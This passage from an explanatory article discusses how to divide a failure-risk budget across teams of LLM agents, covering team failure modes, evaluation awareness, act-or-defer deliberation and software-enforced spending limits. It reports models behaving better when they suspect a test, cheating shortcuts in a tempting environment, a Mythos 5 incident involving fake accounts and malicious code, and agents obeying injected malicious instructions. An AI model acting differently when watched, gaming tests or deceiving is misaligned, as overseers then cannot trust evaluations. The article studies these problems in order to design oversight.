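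Three million runs would also take 125 days if each took an hour and the operator could do 1,000 at once. Updating the model during that time would change the system being tested.

### Failures that belong to no agent

Measuring each agent alone, even perfectly, would miss part of the risk. A report from Australia's Gradient Institute, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), identifies six ways a team of agents can fail even when each agent seems safe alone. It assumes that one organisation controls all the agents. The last column of the table shows how each failure mode would affect a risk budget.

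| Failure mode | What happens | Effect on the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | Mistakes spread and grow as other agents build on them | Later agents fail more often than in their own tests |
| Communication failures | Agents misread messages, lose information or talk in circles | The risk belongs to a pair, so no single share covers it |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs | The shares still add up, but backups help little |
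| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them | A reviewer catches fewer errors than it did alone |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent makes wrong assumptions about what another knows or wants | The risk depends on which agents work together |
| Mixed motives | Each agent pursues a sensible goal of its own, and the team does worse | Every agent can pass its test while the team fails |

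Reid and colleagues focus more on unreliable agents than on deceptive ones because, in 2025, they thought most organisations' risks came from agents that weren't capable enough. The Mythos 5 incident suggests this emphasis is already dated.

Some failures come from the design of the team. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes a study in which Cemri and colleagues examined seven popular frameworks for building agent teams on more than 200 tasks. They found 14 failure modes and sorted them into three groups, one of which covers design faults such as unclear roles and missing rules for when to stop. An operator could test each agent exhaustively on its own and still not discover that a stopping rule is missing.

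An agent's failure rate also depends on the input it receives. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a model that estimates an agent's risk of error separately for correct and incorrect input from earlier agents. Across three kinds of team and three benchmarks, the model improved the prediction of final errors by about 0.05 AUROC, a scale on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That gain is useful for deciding which results to check. But AUROC only measures how well the model ranks risky cases above safe ones, and dividing a risk budget requires the probability that each agent fails.

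### Tests that the model recognises

All these calculations assume that an agent behaves the same way in a test as at work. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an evaluation, according to a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026) on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

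Suppose the model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test. Then only 4% of the runs reveal anything about how it behaves at work, so only 1,200 of 30,000 clean runs count. Those runs show only that the agent's risk is below 0.25%, 25 times its share. A hundred such agents could have a combined risk of 25% against a budget of 1%. The effect is the same as when an agent deliberately understates its risk, whether or not the model intends it.

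That is the worst case, because a model that suspects a test may still behave as it normally would. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses a narrower figure from Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge found signs inside the model that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice. If the model behaved perfectly in 43% of 30,000 runs and normally in the rest, a clean result would show a risk below about 0.018%, which is less than twice the share. The correction could therefore be anywhere from small to very large. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or even in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

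peralice measured the effect directly in one artificial environment that tempts models to cheat. Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The older Fable 5.1 barely reacted, going from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative. Still, if a similar fivefold gap applied to rare failures, a team that measured 1% would really run a risk of about 5%.

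A lower failure rate in a newer model is therefore ambiguous. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests. An operator could reasonably give such a model more work within the same share of the risk budget if the improvement came from better training, but not if it came from better recognition of tests, because the operator would then have learned nothing about how the model behaves at work.

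Measuring an agent's risk on real work avoids this problem, since there is no test to recognise. Reid and colleagues recommend stages of testing that gradually increase exposure to possible harm, and an operator could count the runs without failures at each stage. But failures in real work can cause harm. If an agent's share of the budget is 0.01% per run but its actual risk is 0.1%, 30,000 runs will include about 30 failures. That may be acceptable for mistakes the operator can undo.

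### Dividing the budget by source of error

If a team produces one decision, the operator may not need to divide the budget among agents at all. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, divide it among the ways in which the decision could go wrong. Three language models debate a multiple-choice question, and the system either acts on their answer or passes the question to a person. The budget $\beta$ limits the probability that it acts and is wrong:

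$$\beta = \beta_{\text{cal}} + \beta_{\text{act}} + \beta_{\text{gap}} .$$

The first part covers calibration failure, which means that the system's statistical estimate of its own reliability is too optimistic. The second is the remaining action risk, the chance that an answer is wrong even though it met the required standard. The third, the representation gap, covers information lost when the system summarises a whole debate in two numbers. Wang and colleagues set the first part to 3% and the third to 2%, and leave the rest for the second. The system then works like this:

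1. After each round, average the probabilities that the three models give to each answer. Record the highest average and its lead over the next one.
2. Find the most similar debates (128, 256 or 512 of them) in a collection with known answers, and calculate how often the models were right.
3. Subtract one allowance for differences between those debates and this one, and another for chance. Keep the best result of the three group sizes.
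4. Act if the result is at least $1-\beta_{\text{act}}$. Otherwise hold another round, and after the fourth round pass the question to a person.

The guarantee follows from adding the three parts, as with the union bound. It assumes that the allowances for dissimilar debates and lost information are large enough, which Wang and colleagues can test but not prove.

They tried the method on six sets of questions. On these four it acted often enough to be useful:

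| Question set | Errors if the team answered everything | Budget | Questions acted on | Wrong actions, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 5% | 22% | 75.5% | 2.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 8% | 33% | 84.4% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 16% | 38% | 71.1% | 4.4% |
| LogiQA | 24% | 31% | 27.9% | 3.2% |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that the system used only 9% to 12% of its budget, but they chose each budget on training data so that the system would use at most 10% of it. Every budget was also larger than the error rate of a team that answers every question, so a team with no safeguard would have stayed within it too. A simple confidence threshold, tuned to act on the same proportion of questions, was about as accurate. The advantage of the new method is that it turns a stated budget into a rule before deployment, without searching for a threshold on each task.

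The system can't yet do this for a budget of 1%. With the published settings, the allowance for chance is at least 7.7 percentage points, even if 512 similar debates all ended correctly. The system's confidence in an answer can therefore never exceed 92.3%. Another 5 percentage points of risk are already assigned, so it would never act on a budget below about 12.7%. It can work well just above that. With a budget of 15% on BIG-Bench Hard, it acted on 75% of questions and was right on 99% of those.

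If the budget is 1% and half of it is left for action risk, the same formula requires about 170,000 similar debates without an error. A sharper formula for error-free samples would reduce this to about 1,700, which seems achievable for a common type of question but not for an unusual one.

### Estimates that contradict one another

An operator that can't measure risks might ask the agents to estimate them, but *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) shows that such estimates can be inconsistent when combined. In one example, four specialists each estimated the probability that the largest US stock-market debut by an AI start-up in 2026 would come from a different sector. The four sectors covered every possibility, so the probabilities should have added up to 1, but they added up to 2.50. Each estimate was reasonable by itself, but none of the specialists had information about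 the others' assignments.

Kotawala assembled 1,876 sets of related questions and assigned each question at random to one of four mid-sized models. Before the assignment, every model's own answers were adjusted to be consistent, so any contradiction came from combining models. How often this happened depended on how the questions were related:

| Relation between the questions | Sets with contradictory answers |
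|---|---|
| Exactly one of several outcomes must happen | 94% |
| One statement is the opposite of another | 66% |
| One statement means "A or B" | 43% |
| One statement means "A and B" | 33% |

With stronger models, the first figure was 97.8% of 268 sets, although the average contradiction was 39% smaller. Searching the web for evidence made the contradictions slightly worse on average. Showing specialists the full list of outcomes and one another's answers reduced them by about 40%. A capable planner that could question its specialists repeatedly eliminated them in 200 trials, but it made nearly seven times as many calls.

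For a risk budget, the "A or B" case matters most. Suppose agent A estimates its risk of failure at 2%, agent B estimates its own at 3%, and a supervising agent estimates the risk that at least one of them fails at 1%. These estimates can't all be right, because the risk that at least one fails can't be lower than B's risk alone. If A and B are right, it must be between 3% and 5%.

Kotawala's repair replaces the estimates with the nearest consistent set, measured by squared distance, which for these three numbers is 2% each. The repair is quick, and Kotawala proves that it never moves the estimates further from the true probabilities if those satisfy the stated relations. But here it lowers B's estimate, which an operator with a safety limit should be reluctant to do. Keeping B at 3% and raising the supervisor's figure to 5% would be more cautious. Consistent estimates can also be inaccurate,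 since all three agents may understate their risks by a factor of ten and still give numbers that satisfy the relations.

### Limits that software can enforce

Software can enforce an agent's share of the risk budget by counting tasks, even though it can't measure the agent's failure probability directly. If an agent's risk is at most 0.001% per task, a share of 0.01% allows ten tasks, after which the agent must stop. Software can also check each action before the agent takes it. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) proposes such a check for work with many steps. Before each step, the system estimates the tail risk, meaning the safety cost in bad cases, and compares it with the remaining budget. The step goes ahead if it fits within that budget, and the work stops afterward if the step uses all of it. If the step would exceed the remaining budget, the agent proposes another action, which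 the system also checks.

Letting an agent make repeated proposals raises the chance that a dangerous action is cleared by mistake. Suppose the estimate wrongly clears a dangerous action 5% of the time, and the errors are independent. An agent that proposes ten dangerous actions would then get at least one through about 40% of the time. The system should therefore limit the number of attempts or deduct each one from the agent's risk budget.

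The irreversibility budget from Mohammadi and Bindschaedler puts a numerical limit on a whole fleet. Trusted software outside the agents keeps a running account:

1. An agent proposes an action with lasting effects, such as a purchase.
2. The software identifies the type of action itself, so the agent can't describe a final payment as refundable. If it can't identify the type, it assumes the most expensive one that fits.
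3. It charges a loss that the action should exceed only one time in twenty. In the simulation of purchasing agents, this was 52% of the price.
4. It reserves that amount in the accounts of the agent, its workflow and the firm, or refuses the action if any of them would go over its limit.

The fleet stayed within the firm's limit in all 300 simulated runs, whereas separate caps on each agent had failed every time. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler put the upper bound on the chance of exceeding the limit at 1.3%, slightly above the 1% from the rule for clean runs because they use a two-sided interval. The software approved all the routine purchases before the price alert but only 14% of those in the rush that followed.

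The account is accurate only if its charges are. When the charges were half what they should have been, the fleet exceeded its limit in 32% of runs. When a common shock reduced the recoverable part of each purchase from 75% to 25%, the fleet exceeded its limit in 59% of runs, while the account still showed it within budget. Such common causes are realistic. In public test data, agents working on different tasks met the same malicious instruction, and on average 84% of them took the same outside action.

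Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also cite other proposals from 2026. One sets aside capital to cover a single agent's actions, as an insurer might. Another, for military agents, gives them a fixed allowance of irreversible actions and requires a human to authorise more. These schemes limit money or actions, and none gives each agent a share of a failure probability. No company appears to have publicly described a deployed team of agents that uses such shares.

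Limits on spending and computation are much more common than risk limits and easily confused with them. *BAGEN* (2026) tests whether agents can estimate how many tokens (the units of text that models process) or how much money they still need, and warn when they will run out. In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026), the budget is the total computation that a team of agents with shared errors may use. A token limit is simple to enforce because software can count tokens exactly. But token use is a poor measure of risk, since an agent can delete a database with a few dozen tokens or use millions to write a harmless summary.

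### Tiers or numbers?

An operator could give up on probabilities and sort agents into tiers, for example:

- agents that can only read;
- agents that can make changes the operator can reverse;
- agents that can act irreversibly, but only with a person's approval.

The main argument for tiers is that they rest on facts an operator can check, such as whether an agent has permission to send money. That permission doesn't change when the agent recognises a test. A share of 0.01% that nobody has verified may be worse than no number, because it gives a false impression of precision. Reid and colleagues don't propose these tiers, but their report supports the worry behind them. They warn that scientific understanding of language models is still too limited for any one assessment to be trusted, and advise combining several kinds of evidence.

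Like the caps on the fifty purchasing agents, a tier limits what each agent may do but not what all the agents may do in total.

The two approaches work better together. Tiers can set what each agent may do, and a shared account can limit how much they all do in total. If the account charges every irreversible purchase at its full price, the firm can't lose more than its limit on those purchases, even if every agent fails at once. This limit holds without estimating probabilities or assuming that agents fail independently. However, charging the full price prevents some useful work. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's tests with a mixture of refundable and final purchases, charges based on the type of purchase allowed 1.8 times as much spending as a cap on the full price. A shared account also works only for harms that have a price. A leaked medical record has no agreed price, so the operator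 would have to control that risk through permissions.
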